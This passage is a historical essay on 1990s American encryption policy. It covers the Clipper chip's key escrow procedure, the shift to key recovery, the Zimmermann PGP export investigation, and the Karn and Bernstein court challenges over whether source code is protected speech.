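Applying exclusive-or to the two components gives back the unit key. Suppose a thief steals only the first component, and its first bit is 0. The key's first bit then matches the first bit of the other component, which the thief doesn't know. The thief can't work out any of the other bits either, so all 256 possible keys remain equally likely. A thief with only the second component learns nothing more, because the random bits conceal the key there too.

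Cutting the key in half would have been much less secure. Each agency would have held 40 of the 80 bits, so a dishonest official would have had to search for only the other 40, which would have taken about as much work as breaking export-grade encryption.

### From court order to decrypted call

In 1994 much of the procedure still relied on people carrying floppy disks. Denning and Smid set out these steps:

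1. An agency obtains a court order for a wiretap and takes it to the telephone company, which relays the calls to a monitoring site.
2. If an agent suspects encryption, the site passes the calls through a Decrypt Processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board. The machine uses the family key to open the access field and displays the chip's serial number.
3. The agency sends both key holders a certificate that gives the legal basis and duration of the wiretap, the chip's serial number and the serial number of the Decrypt Processor. A government lawyer confirms that the wiretap is authorised.
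4. Two officers from each key holder open a double-locked safe, copy the component for that chip onto a disk and carry it to the monitoring site.
5. The officers check that they have the right Decrypt Processor and load their disks. The machine combines the components into the unit key.
6. The unit key decrypts the session key, and the session key decrypts both sides of the conversation.
7. When the court order expires, the agent tells the machine to erase the unit key, and each key holder receives a confirmation. If none arrives, the key holders alert the Justice Department.

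The keys would have been hard to steal. Officers from both key holders had to be present whenever the factory programmed chips, and they kept the key components encrypted and sealed in tamper-evident packages. But splitting a key protects it only while the components are apart, and the complete key also existed in the factory's workstation and later in the police machine. NIST acknowledged that the chip's design did not enforce two-party control, so this protection depended on staff following the rules.

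Anyone who had the unit key could also decrypt any recorded call the telephone had ever made or would make. When a company raised this point, NIST replied that procedures for controlling the key were outside the scope of the standard. A later design was meant to erase keys automatically, but in 1994 the agent had to give the command. By mid-1994 the key holders had not released a key for a real investigation, so the procedure was untested.

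### AT&T's telephone and the federal standard

The government announced Clipper when it did because of an AT&T product. In 1992 the company finished testing the TSD 3600, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and base and encrypted calls with DES at the push of a button. In a briefing for the National Security Council, Sessions (1993), then the FBI's director, proposed that AT&T use the Clipper chip instead. The government would buy 9,000 of the boxes at about $1,000 each, probably with money the Justice Department had confiscated from criminals. AT&T agreed to change the chip.

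NIST asked for comments on the proposed standard in July 1993. It heard from 22 companies and industry groups and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed. Many objected to the secret cipher or feared that a ban on other encryption would follow. EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of the messages, so the numbers overstate how many people had reached this view independently. But opposition extended beyond EFF's supporters. Kehl and colleagues cite a CNN/Time poll of March 1994 in which 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip.

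The Commerce Department approved the standard anyway in February 1994, though it was voluntary even for federal agencies. Officials told the National Research Council that they hoped Clipper would become the usual choice in the private market too. If it sold well enough, unescrowed telephones might become scarce and expensive, and the council doubted that buyers would then have a real choice.

That never happened. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its secure telephone devices, but that figure covers four models, two of which had no Clipper chip. The model that contained only Clipper went mainly to the government. Matt Blaze, who worked for AT&T at the time, recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

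NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Even if all 15,000 devices had contained Clipper, the running cost would have been more than $1,000 per device each year, about the price of the device. But the same agencies also had to hold keys for encryption cards that the Defense Department was ordering for its computers. These cards used Skipjack, and one order was for 750,000 of them. The National Research Council saw few problems with this use, since an employer was keeping the keys to its own work.

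In 1994 Blaze found a flaw that could let people use Clipper's encryption without the police being able to decrypt it. Kehl and colleagues call this the "final death blow" to the chip. The flaw was embarrassing, but it was a problem for the police, not for callers worried about eavesdroppers, and most of the opposition began before Blaze found it. Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed people on both sides, attribute the end of escrow mainly to the industry's argument that it would hold back American firms abroad. NIST did not formally withdraw its *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) until 19 October 2015, according to its page for the standard.

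### From escrow to key recovery

The administration began redesigning the policy within months of approving the standard. In July 1994 Vice President Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, whose bill would have loosened the export rules. He offered to work with industry on a system that could run in software, would not need a secret cipher, and would let private companies hold the keys. Such a system would meet several objections to Clipper, but not the objection to government access.

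In 1995 officials added an incentive for escrow: firms could export software with 64-bit keys as easily as 40-bit software if they escrowed the keys. Draft rules from that November, which the National Research Council reprinted, required that the encryption not work until the keys were in escrow, and that the product not exchange encrypted messages with any product that lacked escrow. The key holders needed certification from the American government or from a foreign government that had a suitable agreement with it.

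The 64-bit limit seems unnecessary for police, who don't need to break the cipher if they have a spare key. The council's discussion of foreign intelligence suggests that the NSA still had a reason to want short keys, because an agency that sifts large volumes of traffic gains little from keys it must request one at a time. Vendors and their customers would have had to accept both key escrow and the limit on key length.

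In July 1996 the administration adopted the term "key recovery", with private firms expected to hold the keys. In October it offered firms two years in which they could export products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery, if they committed to building key recovery into later products. The National Research Council had proposed the same key length a few months earlier, but without that commitment.

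Eleven of the firms that accepted, including IBM, formed the Key Recovery Alliance that October to develop the technology. Its membership later passed 50 by some counts, but Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems* puts it at 30 and says the alliance disbanded in 1999 under pressure from civil rights groups. Membership is weak evidence that customers wanted key recovery, because the firms stood to gain export licences from it.

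### The 1997 report on the risks

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists published the most detailed technical case against the policy, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). It examined what any system would have to do to satisfy the government, and what would follow from that, rather than assessing a particular product. Police would need to obtain keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge. They would need keys to live communications as well as stored files, and almost everyone would have to use the system.

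Businesses that want to recover their own files need very little of this. A manager in the same office can keep the spare key and recognise the person who asks for it. Recovery can usually wait until office hours, and the business has no reason to hide it from the user. Abelson and colleagues thought hiding recovery from the user was particularly harmful, because the owner of a key has the most reason to notice its misuse.

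#### New points of failure

Without key recovery, an attacker has to target the two people communicating. With it, the attacker can also target the company or agency that holds the keys, and might bribe or blackmail its staff. A collection of many people's keys is worth more to a thief than any one person's, and each encrypted message has to include information about where its key is held. Several commercial products encrypted every user's keys with the key holder's single public key, so anyone who stole the matching private key could have decrypted every user's messages. Splitting keys between several holders reduces this danger, but Abelson and colleagues calculated that it at least doubles the holders' costs.

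Key recovery also removes a protection called forward secrecy. Two telephones can create a key for one call and destroy it when the call ends. Nobody can then decrypt a recording of the call, even by stealing the telephones. The police can decrypt the call later only if something that can unlock it still exists, and in Clipper this was the unit key.

#### Scale and cost

Clipper's careful procedures suited a small system. Its factory could program about 120 chips an hour, so working eight hours a day for 250 days a year, it would make 240,000 chips. The report forecast about 100 million internet users by 2000. NIST planned to automate the work, but much of the safety that Denning and Smid described came from officers watching each other and carrying sealed packages.

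The report described a system with thousands of encryption products and key holders, and hundreds of billions of session keys. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might request a key. A key holder would have two hours to verify the officer, the court order and the target, find the right key and send it securely. Electronic identification would not solve the problem, because a criminal who stole an officer's signing key could use it to forge requests for other people's keys.

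The paper covers cost in less detail, mentioning "potentially many billions of dollars" without showing how it arrived at that figure. Blaze, one of its eleven authors, told a reporter in Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997) that engineers could provide encryption "essentially for free" and that key recovery would make it expensive.

The report's central claim, that a second way to read a message adds some risk, is hard to dispute, and the National Research Council had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. But the report doesn't estimate how often keys would leak, so it doesn't establish how large the risk is. The size of the risk also depends on what key escrow is compared with. The council observed that most telephone calls and computer files had no encryption at all, so widespread use of escrowed encryption would have made them safer. Abelson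 and colleagues compared key recovery with the strong encryption that firms were ready to build into their products at almost no cost. Their comparison was the better one because the policy was meant to shape the next generation of products.

The 1998 edition of *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* described its own main finding as "substantively unchallenged". The finding may have had unexpected support from inside the NSA. Bruce Schneier, one of the paper's eleven authors, wrote in *WORD IN EDGEWISE* that an internal NSA report had also found that the risks of key recovery outweighed the advantages.

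### Replies at home and refusals abroad

Ten days after the 1997 report came out, Dorothy Denning restated her position in *Declaration on Encryption Policy* (Denning, 1997), which addressed the same subject but did not mention the report. She accepted that systems with government access had costs and risks, and wanted pilot projects to measure them. She considered it "cause for rejection" if key recovery failed to provide safe and affordable products. She opposed restrictions on encryption inside the United States, and did not think that criminals' use of encryption so far justified compulsory key recovery.

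Denning also considered Clipper a working example of escrow with very high security and low risk, though expensive and of little use to businesses that wanted to recover data. The design partly supports her view, but her 1994 article with Smid explicitly left out any assessment of how well the safeguards worked, and the telephones sold too slowly to provide one. Pilots would have been a sensible way to test the safeguards. They could have measured the cost of running a key holder and how often mistakes occurred, but a small pilot would not have attracted the thieves and foreign spies that a worldwide system would.

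Stewart Baker suggested that foreign customers could leave their keys in their own country. The draft rules of 1995 already allowed for this by letting foreign governments certify key holders, but only after those governments reached an agreement with the US government that met American police and security requirements. Abelson and colleagues expected that many countries would want their own key holders, which they saw as part of the problem of scale. They also warned that a country's police might use their access to help its companies.

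The plan therefore depended on other governments, and the administration failed to win over enough of them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines on encryption in March 1997. American officials had hoped for an endorsement of key escrow, but the guidelines only permitted lawful access to keys or readable text and left the choice to each government. The European Commission was more openly sceptical that October, warning that restrictions on encryption could stop law-abiding people from protecting themselves without stopping criminals from using it. Without an international system, American products with key recovery would have to compete abroad with products that lacked it.

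### Why the approved alternative found few buyers

Clipper's poor sales do not prove that buyers rejected escrow. All four AT&T models sold badly, including those without Clipper, perhaps because they cost about $1,000 and a caller could use one only if the person at the other end had one too.

The National Research Council listed several products that companies were developing on their own to let an organisation recover its encrypted data. Nortel's Entrust gave a network administrator access to all the staff's encrypted files, even after an employee had left, and a business edition of PGP could let an employer read messages that its staff sent or received. Firms evidently saw a market for key recovery when the customer decided who held the spare keys.

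The government's version of key escrow was meant to serve the police, and few customers would choose a product for that reason, so it had to offer them something else. Clipper offered a stronger cipher than DES, but American firms could already sell strong encryption without escrow in the United States. The export licences of 1996 were more attractive because firms could not get them any other way. But they were attractive only while the export controls lasted, so the government could not relax the controls without losing its means of promoting key recovery.

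Clipper's supporters had a good answer to the objection that no criminal would buy a telephone to which the government had the key. The National Research Council thought many criminals would use whatever was convenient and forget about the escrow, just as they talked on telephones they knew the police could tap. Officials accepted that careful criminals would find something else. But this argument depended on escrow being built into the telephones and software most people already used, and it never was. The 1990s therefore provide no evidence of how many criminals escrow would have caught, or how often thieves would have stolen the keys. Nor do they show how an approved product would have fared if Congress had banned its rivals. The police and intelligence agencies had privately predicted that a voluntary scheme would not be enough, and nothing that happened to Clipper or key recovery contradicted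 that prediction.

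## The PGP investigation and what counts as exporting code

Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free encryption program for personal computers, in June 1991. It was already available when the administration was promoting the Clipper chip and, unlike the chip, it had no spare key for the government. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the arms export rules. The case never reached court, so no judge had to decide whether putting a program on an American computer counts as exporting it.

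### Why Zimmermann hurried

Zimmermann was a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado. According to *Cryptic Controversy* (Stay, 1997), he spent six months writing PGP. He worked from published research, and his contribution was to make public-key encryption convenient on a home computer. PGP also helped users know whose public key they had, by letting two strangers rely on intermediaries they both trusted to vouch for each other's keys.

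Zimmermann hurried to release PGP because of a sentence that Senator Joe Biden had inserted in a U.S. anti-crime bill, *Senate Bill 266* (1991). It expressed "the sense of Congress" that communications companies and equipment makers should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law authorised it. The sentence had no legal force, but in *Why I Wrote PGP* Zimmermann worried that a real law on the same lines would force manufacturers to build "trap doors" into their products. He told the Senate in 1996 that he had wanted Americans to have cryptography before it became illegal, and had given PGP away so that it would spread widely.

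Opponents defeated the measure soon after PGP came out. Even if it had been binding law, it might not have covered a free program written by a private individual rather than a communications company or equipment maker. But Zimmermann had guessed correctly where policy was heading, since the FBI was privately asking for compulsory access less than two years later.

Zimmermann maintained throughout the investigation that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, according to *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), a note from IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The Independent reported that a friend had copied it there. The friend's copy went to USENET, whose discussion groups had subscribers around the world. Zimmermann had been careful to say that nobody should use or download PGP outside the United States. But in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, his lawyer,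 Philip Dubois, described the release as a political statement and said that his client "wanted people to have it and pass it around".

PGP soon turned up in London and Moscow, and volunteers improved it and adapted it to other kinds of computers. In October 1993, on the day Boris Yeltsin's forces shelled the Russian parliament, a man in Latvia wrote to tell Zimmermann that PGP was "widespread from Baltic to Far East". Drug dealers also used it to hide their accounts. PGP remained a program for enthusiasts, and most people who sent e-mail never used it.

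### The investigation, 1993 to 1996

Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of PGP, according to Reason's *Code Blues*. By then it had been circulating for 20 months. A federal grand jury in San Jose took up the case and subpoenaed two companies on 9 September. The New York Times' *Federal Inquiry on Software* (1993) identified them as ViaCrypt of Phoenix, which planned to sell a licensed version of PGP, and Austin Code Works of Texas, which sold a version that programmers could build into their own products. The grand jury wanted all their records on the international distribution of PGP. The editorial *Cryptography Fires Up the Feds* complained that nobody had told either firm why. Steele (1993), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, pointed out that ViaCrypt sold the relevant products only inside the United States. The foundation advised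 everyone involved to hand over the documents because they had nothing to hide.

Zimmermann faced up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. On 9 November 1994, Customs officers stopped him at Dulles airport near Washington as he returned from a speaking trip to Europe. They searched his luggage and questioned him about the case. He said in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a sworn statement for Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit, that the officers knew he had a lawyer and refused his repeated requests to have one present.

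Why the government pursued him is still unclear. Jarvis and Martin note that Customs opened the investigation two months before the White House announced Clipper, and suggest that someone may have encouraged it to remove an obstacle to key escrow. However, they found nothing to show who instigated it, and the timing alone is weak evidence.

The National Research Council offered a less conspiratorial explanation: two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not threaten national security, but 20 million might. The export rules did not mention the number of users, so officials worried about PGP's growing popularity could rely only on the rules' broad language on exports. This fits what Stewart Baker said about the NSA's priorities, though it also means the government was investigating one man for the spread of a program that thousands of other people had copied.

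On 11 January 1996 William Keane, the federal prosecutor in San Jose, closed the case. In a letter that Dubois published in *News Release*, he wrote that Zimmermann would not face prosecution "in connection with the posting to USENET in June 1991". The prosecutor's office declined to charge anyone else over the posting and refused to give its reasons. Keane did not want the decision treated as a precedent. In a newspaper remark that McCullagh (1996) passed on to a mailing list in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*, he cautioned "against concluding the Internet is now free for export".

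Peter Junger, a law professor who was fighting his own case over the export rules, thought the prosecutors had run out of time. Junger (1996), in *Re: ITARs effects*, guessed that they could not prove Zimmermann had made the code available, or did not want a judge to examine their reading of the law, or both. The usual time limit for charging federal crimes is five years, so they had about five months left for the original posting. Junger's explanation is plausible, but he opposed the rules and had no inside knowledge.

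### When an upload becomes an export

To convict Zimmermann, prosecutors would have had to show that he was responsible for the posting, that he had acted wilfully, and that the posting was an export. The State Department's regulations defined export as "sending or taking a defense article out of the United States in any manner". That definition works well for physical goods such as rifles, which someone has to ship. But when a person in California copies a file to a computer in California, and a stranger in Oslo later copies it from there, the definition does not settle which of them sent it out of the country.

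If the upload is the export, an American who offers encryption software to other Americans over the internet commits a crime, even though the law allows anyone to distribute it inside the country. If the download is the export, the exporter is a foreigner whom American police may never find, and the uploader has at most helped. A USENET posting was probably easier to call an export than a file on a website, because USENET automatically delivered copies to subscribers everywhere, though the poster had no list of who they were.

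People on both sides assumed the government would take the stricter view. Danny Weitzner of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told *Reason* that merely posting encryption software was "tantamount to exporting it". Junger wrote that the government's lawyer in his case had made it "quite clear" that officials would treat putting encryption software on a website as a violation. The National Research Council nevertheless found that citizens, universities and companies were often unsure whether they could legally give such software away online. It also reported critics' reply that the government's logic would require stopping international telephone calls too, since an American might discuss cryptography on one.

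There was also an argument that the rules did not apply to PGP at all. They exempted technical information in the public domain, such as anything sold in bookshops or available in public libraries, and many software developers thought that a program free to everyone must qualify. The opposing argument, Stay explained, was that the Munitions List named encryption software separately from technical data, and a listed item needed a licence however many people already had it. The State Department took this second view. In a letter of November 1993, which the critique *Crypto Controls in the USA* (1994) quotes, the head of its licensing office wrote that the exemptions for technical data "do not apply to cryptographic software and source code".

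The National Research Council knew of only one government explanation of the rules on cryptographic technical data, a State Department newsletter from February 1980. According to the newsletter, people needed approval before disclosing such data to foreigners at a conference or in an informal discussion, but not before publishing it within the United States. The passage the council reprinted did not mention computer networks, where publishing data in the United States can also disclose it to foreigners.

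Some distributors tried to screen out foreign visitors, but their precautions were easy to defeat. One download page of the period, *Encryption Software Access*, asked visitors whether they and their computers were in the United States or Canada, and whether they were citizens or permanent residents. A foreigner could falsely choose "Yes", and an American who answered truthfully could download the program and repost it elsewhere. Once a foreign site had a copy, nobody abroad needed the American one. The questions were probably more useful to the distributor, who could blame anyone who gave a false answer.

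The Commerce Department, which took over export controls on most encryption in December 1996, wrote a requirement to screen downloads into its regulations. In January 2000 it dropped that requirement for source code that was publicly available. Under the new rule, a publisher only had to notify the department's export bureau, BXA, of the code's internet address by the time the code was posted, and could do so by e-mail.

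### The same program on paper

The State Department was more lenient with printed source code. On 2 March 1994 it ruled that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, including its source code, was in the public domain and outside the department's control. The ruling did not cover the disks that went with the book, and Phil Karn tested their status a week later.

The difference came partly from concern about free speech. The public-domain exemption was the government's attempt to balance security against the First Amendment, and requiring a licence for books looks much more like censorship than requiring one for disks. The rules were also absurd without an exemption. *Crypto Controls in the USA* had concluded from them that most large libraries and bookshops in America were stocking munitions.

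There was also a security argument for restricting the disk. Cryptographers joked that officials must think terrorists can't type. The National Research Council replied that typing in the code is an extra step in which an adversary can make mistakes. No single barrier keeps a capability from adversaries, but several together may keep part of it from some of them. The council also thought that allowing the disk to be exported would have made it hard to refuse licences for similar software. These are fair points about a determined opponent in a hurry, but they are weaker for a program that thousands of people want, because only one of them has to type it correctly and share the result.

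MIT Press tested the distinction in 1995 with *PGP: Source Code and Internals*, a $55 book containing the complete source code of PGP version 2.6.2. On 24 January it sent proofs to the State Department with a letter asking for confirmation that the book needed no licence. In the letter, MIT Press openly explained that people could read the typeface and computers could scan it, and that anyone who scanned the pages and compiled the result would have a working encryption program.

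The editor, Robert Prior, described what followed in another statement for Bernstein's lawsuit. By the account of Prior, in *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*, officials told him to expect an answer in 20 to 30 days. He telephoned every week or two and kept reminding them that MIT Press meant to export the book in the ordinary way. In April he asked for faster handling. On 6 June, with no reply after more than four months, the press published the book and shipped it to its British warehouse, to bookshops in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan, and to individual buyers in many countries. (Zimmermann's declaration gives March as the publication date, but Prior was handling the schedule and gives a much fuller account.)

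On the same day, Prior's contact at the State Department told him that the Commerce Department considered the book generally available to the public. The contact also said informally that the NSA wanted it controlled as a munition, but he could not put that in writing. The government never issued a ruling and did nothing to stop the book, which sold out two printings. So for seven months, Customs was investigating Zimmermann over PGP's appearance abroad while a university press was openly selling its source code there.

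In 1997, volunteers in Europe deliberately used printed source code to get around the controls on a newer version, PGP 5.0. They scanned the books, corrected the errors and released a working program. The books had left the United States lawfully because the Commerce Department had kept the old distinction between printed and electronic code. In a letter to Karn, the department confirmed that printed encryption source code needed no licence, while the same code in electronic form was subject to its rules. People still had to spend time scanning and proofreading, but the distinction did not keep the program from anyone, since one successful scan could supply everybody else.

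### What the threat of prosecution deterred

If the aim was to contain PGP, the investigation failed. It began after the program had spread and could not remove the copies people already had. The subpoena to ViaCrypt did not prevent a commercial version from appearing, and by mid-1996 Zimmermann was chairman of a company selling encryption. He argued that someone else would have written such a program anyway.

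The effect on other people is harder to judge. The journalist Simson Garfinkel told AP (1996) that the government wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial but still wanted "everyone scared". Someone who decides not to publish a program usually leaves no record, so nobody can count how often this happened, but a few cases are well documented.

The export laws also affected Apache, the free program that became the most widely used web server. Its developers had built on an earlier server from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). In May 1995 NCSA told them that, according to the NSA, its server code broke the same laws that made it illegal to send PGP abroad. The code contained no encryption, only "hooks", places where a user could attach a separate encryption library. The Apache developers said in a notice that they had removed every version before 0.6.5 from their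 site. They wrote that they supported digital privacy and disliked giving in, but didn't want to become "a couple more martyrs" or have their computer confiscated.

The loss was small because no major site relied on the hooks, but the removal affected Americans as much as foreigners. *Declaration of Brian Behlendorf* explains that the project had members from Australia to Poland and could not maintain separate versions for the United States and everyone else. Behlendorf, a co-founder, added that he had become afraid to write any software that someone could modify to add encryption, which includes nearly all communication software.

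Michael Paul Johnson, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an encryption program for his master's thesis and distributed it as shareware, software that users may copy and pass on. He sent the NSA a copy as a courtesy, and the agency replied that he could distribute it freely within the United States but that the rules restricted its export. Johnson wrote in *Declaration of Michael Paul Johnson* that shareware "simply can not be recalled". His job required a security clearance, and he was afraid of losing it, so he stopped publishing cryptography.

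When he tried again in 1993, he spent hours on the phone with officials who would not tell him what would make a program exportable. He asked one official whether the NSA would tell him what key length was acceptable if 40 bits was too long, and the official answered, "No. Probably not." More than a year later, he got approval for a product with an effective key of only 32 bits, on condition that he keep the source code secret. By then, programmers abroad had released good alternatives.

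Some companies also chose not to apply to export their products. Security officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications to export encryption. Companies replied that they had never submitted some products because officials had warned them in preliminary talks to expect a refusal. The high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that the rules were lenient.

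Johnson and Behlendorf gave their statements to help Bernstein defeat the export rules, and his lawyers had good reason to choose witnesses whom the rules had frightened. But the Apache notice supports Behlendorf's account, and both men described specific dealings with officials that the government could have contradicted. The evidence that Zimmermann's case in particular deterred them is weaker. Johnson first backed down after a warning about his own program, and Apache acted on a message from the NSA that the NCSA passed on. The law and direct contact with officials would probably have been enough to deter them, though the Apache developers plainly had PGP in mind.

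MIT Press knew about the investigation and went ahead anyway, but it was publishing a book and had a university behind it. Johnson risked losing a clearance, and the Apache volunteers had only one machine. The threat worked best on people the government could identify who did not want to fight. It did much less to limit what a determined user could get. The Apache developers expected a foreign site to restore the missing code and promised to link to it.

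## Whether publishing code or model weights is protected speech

The government dropped its case against Phil Zimmermann before a judge had to rule on it, but three other Americans challenged the export rules in court. Phil Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each argued that the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", protects people who publish encryption source code. No binding appellate ruling ever struck down the controls, although the usual summary is that the courts agreed with them and did. That summary rests on a May 1999 ruling, which the press freedom group RCFP reported in *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The appeals court withdrew the ruling less than five months later.

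### What code says and what it does

A prior restraint is a rule that forbids publication unless the government first permits it. American courts are more suspicious of these rules than of almost any other limit on speech, for two reasons. Writers who need an official's permission tend to censor themselves, and an official who refuses permission can easily hide a bad motive. A licensing scheme for speech can still be lawful if it limits the official's discretion and has procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court listed three in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a film censorship case of 1965:

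1. The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. The applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge.
3. An official who wants to suppress the work must go to court and prove the case for doing so.

Judges disagree about whether the third safeguard applies to every scheme. A very narrow exception covers publications that would surely do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, but the government never claimed that Bernstein's program was one.

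Courts consider a rule's purpose as well as how it operates. If the government restricts speech because of its message, judges apply strict scrutiny and uphold the rule only if it is the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest. If the government has some other reason, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that requires the rule to serve an important interest and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. This test comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a protester who burned his draft card. The government could punish him because it had reasons for protecting draft cards that were unrelated to his opinions.

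A law can restrict code for what it expresses, such as comments criticising the NSA, or for what it does, such as encrypting with keys longer than 40 bits. Encryption source code is difficult to classify because the same lines explain a method to a programmer and, once compiled, carry it out. In Bernstein's case, a State Department official told the court that the NSA wanted encryption software controlled "solely on the basis of what it does". If judges accepted this, the government would face only the easier test for restrictions on what code does. But it could still lose, because a licensing scheme with a neutral purpose can be an unlawful prior restraint.

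### Karn's disk

Karn's case produced the first ruling on a free-speech claim against the controls, and he lost. The State Department had let the textbook *Applied Cryptography* leave the country but classified a disk containing the book's source code as a munition. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Richey, a federal judge in Washington, began by describing the lawsuit as a classic example of people "needlessly" invoking the courts over a policy that belonged to the President and Congress.

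Karn first claimed that treating the book and the disk differently was arbitrary. Richey dismissed this claim because the arms export law barred courts from reviewing the government's decision to list something as a defence article. Karn had argued that the bar covered only the writing of the list, so judges could still decide whether a particular disk was on it. Richey found this reading "strained and unreasonable".

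The law could not bar constitutional claims, so Richey had to consider whether the controls violated free speech. He assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the source code and the comments on the disk. He found that the government wanted to control the disk because it would help foreigners hide their communications, not because of the ideas it expressed, so the O'Brien test applied.

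Karn replied that the ciphers were already available abroad, or were so weak that the NSA could break them, so controlling the disk achieved nothing. Richey would not examine this argument. The President had decided that the spread of encryption products harmed the United States, and Richey called Karn's objection a disagreement with foreign policy disguised as a dispute about facts. He added that without the controls, foreigners would undoubtedly have more encryption products to choose from. Karn had conceded that using the code in the book took more time and effort than using the disk, and Richey thought this was a rational basis for treating them differently.

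Richey had good reason to find that the government cared about the disk's function, but his refusal to look at the evidence is harder to defend. Under the O'Brien test, a court must decide whether a rule furthers an important interest, and a judge who accepts the government's word on that has little left to decide.

Karn appealed. While the appeal was pending, the Commerce Department took over regulating most encryption exports, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court. Richey died that March, and the case went to another judge. After the government allowed published source code to be exported in January 2000, Karn agreed to let the court dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. In Karn (2000), *The Applied Cryptography Case*, he wrote that this was less satisfying than winning, but that "for all practical purposes I got everything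 I wanted".

### Bernstein's Snuffle

Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program that encrypts with a hash function, as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He did so partly to show that controlling encryption but not hash functions was absurd. He described the method in an academic paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and in English instructions that followed the code almost word for word. The source code left out the hash function, so the version he sent to the State Department could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

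The department told Bernstein he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that the paper was exempt.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss the case and held that source code was speech. That December, Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, found that the department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. The government had just moved control of most encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein added that department to his lawsuit. In August 1997 Patel ruled against the new regulations too, because they denied encryption programs the exemption that other software received if it was already public or available from foreign sources. She ordered the government not to enforce the rules against Bernstein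 or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle. Two weeks later she suspended the order while the government appealed.

#### The majority of the appeals panel

Judges Fletcher, Bright and Nelson heard the appeal in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) and ruled two to one in Bernstein's favour. Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion. She first had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the whole licensing scheme without applying for a licence. Under Supreme Court precedent, he could if the scheme gave officials broad power to favour some speakers over others and was closely enough connected to expression.

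The rules easily met the first condition, because they let officials refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" and gave no more specific guidance. The government promised not to discriminate by content, but Fletcher gave this no weight, because prior restraint law exists so that speakers do not have to rely on an official's good faith.

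The second condition depended on what source code is. Bernstein had submitted statements from cryptographers and programmers who used source code to explain their methods, and the government had offered no evidence against them. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. It lets them state a method precisely, and colleagues can compile it and test whether it is secure. She said it made no difference that they could explain the method in English, since the government could not require licenses for economics papers with equations just because Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without them.

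The government answered that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that it cannot do so until someone compiles it. More importantly, she objected that the government's argument would let "one drop" of functionality cancel all protection. Under that rule, she wrote, the Supreme Court would have begun O'Brien's case by asking whether his burning draft card had kept him warm.

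The licensing scheme then failed because it lacked safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but referred applications had no deadline. Rejected applicants could appeal within the Commerce Department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but they could not then go to court. These faults were enough to decide the case, so the majority did not consider whether the government also had to start court proceedings itself.

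Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, expressed no opinion about object code, and left open whether strict or intermediate scrutiny would apply to a better scheme. It let Patel's order stand for object code and hardware only because the regulations did not separate them from source code and the judges would not rewrite the rules line by line. A new scheme with clear criteria, deadlines and access to a judge might have survived. But Fletcher warned that any effort to stop the spread of scientific ideas, as distinct from products, would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

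#### The dissent

Thomas Nelson accepted that Bernstein used source code to express ideas, but he thought such uses were unusual and that exporting the code was "more like conduct than speech". Most people who obtain encryption source code want to protect their messages, which they can do with the code after a few keystrokes. They cannot read it and do not want to discuss it. The rules also covered encryption hardware, and they exempted printed articles, even those containing source code. To Nelson, this showed that the government was regulating a tool and had no interest in suppressing research.

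Nelson would have lifted Patel's order and let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to his own work, a claim Nelson thought Bernstein might well win. Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but saw merit in Nelson's point about function, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

Judge Fletcher considered what cryptographers do with source code, while Judge Nelson considered what most people do with it. Fletcher's argument was stronger on the evidence before the court, because the government had not tried to show how often people exported source code just to run it. Nelson's description probably fits a finished and popular program such as PGP much better than it fits Snuffle, which did not work as submitted.

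#### How the case ended

On 30 September 1999, the appeals court ordered a rehearing of *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, which therefore has no force as precedent (Hug, 1999). The larger group never heard the case because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. In April, the court sent the case back to Patel.

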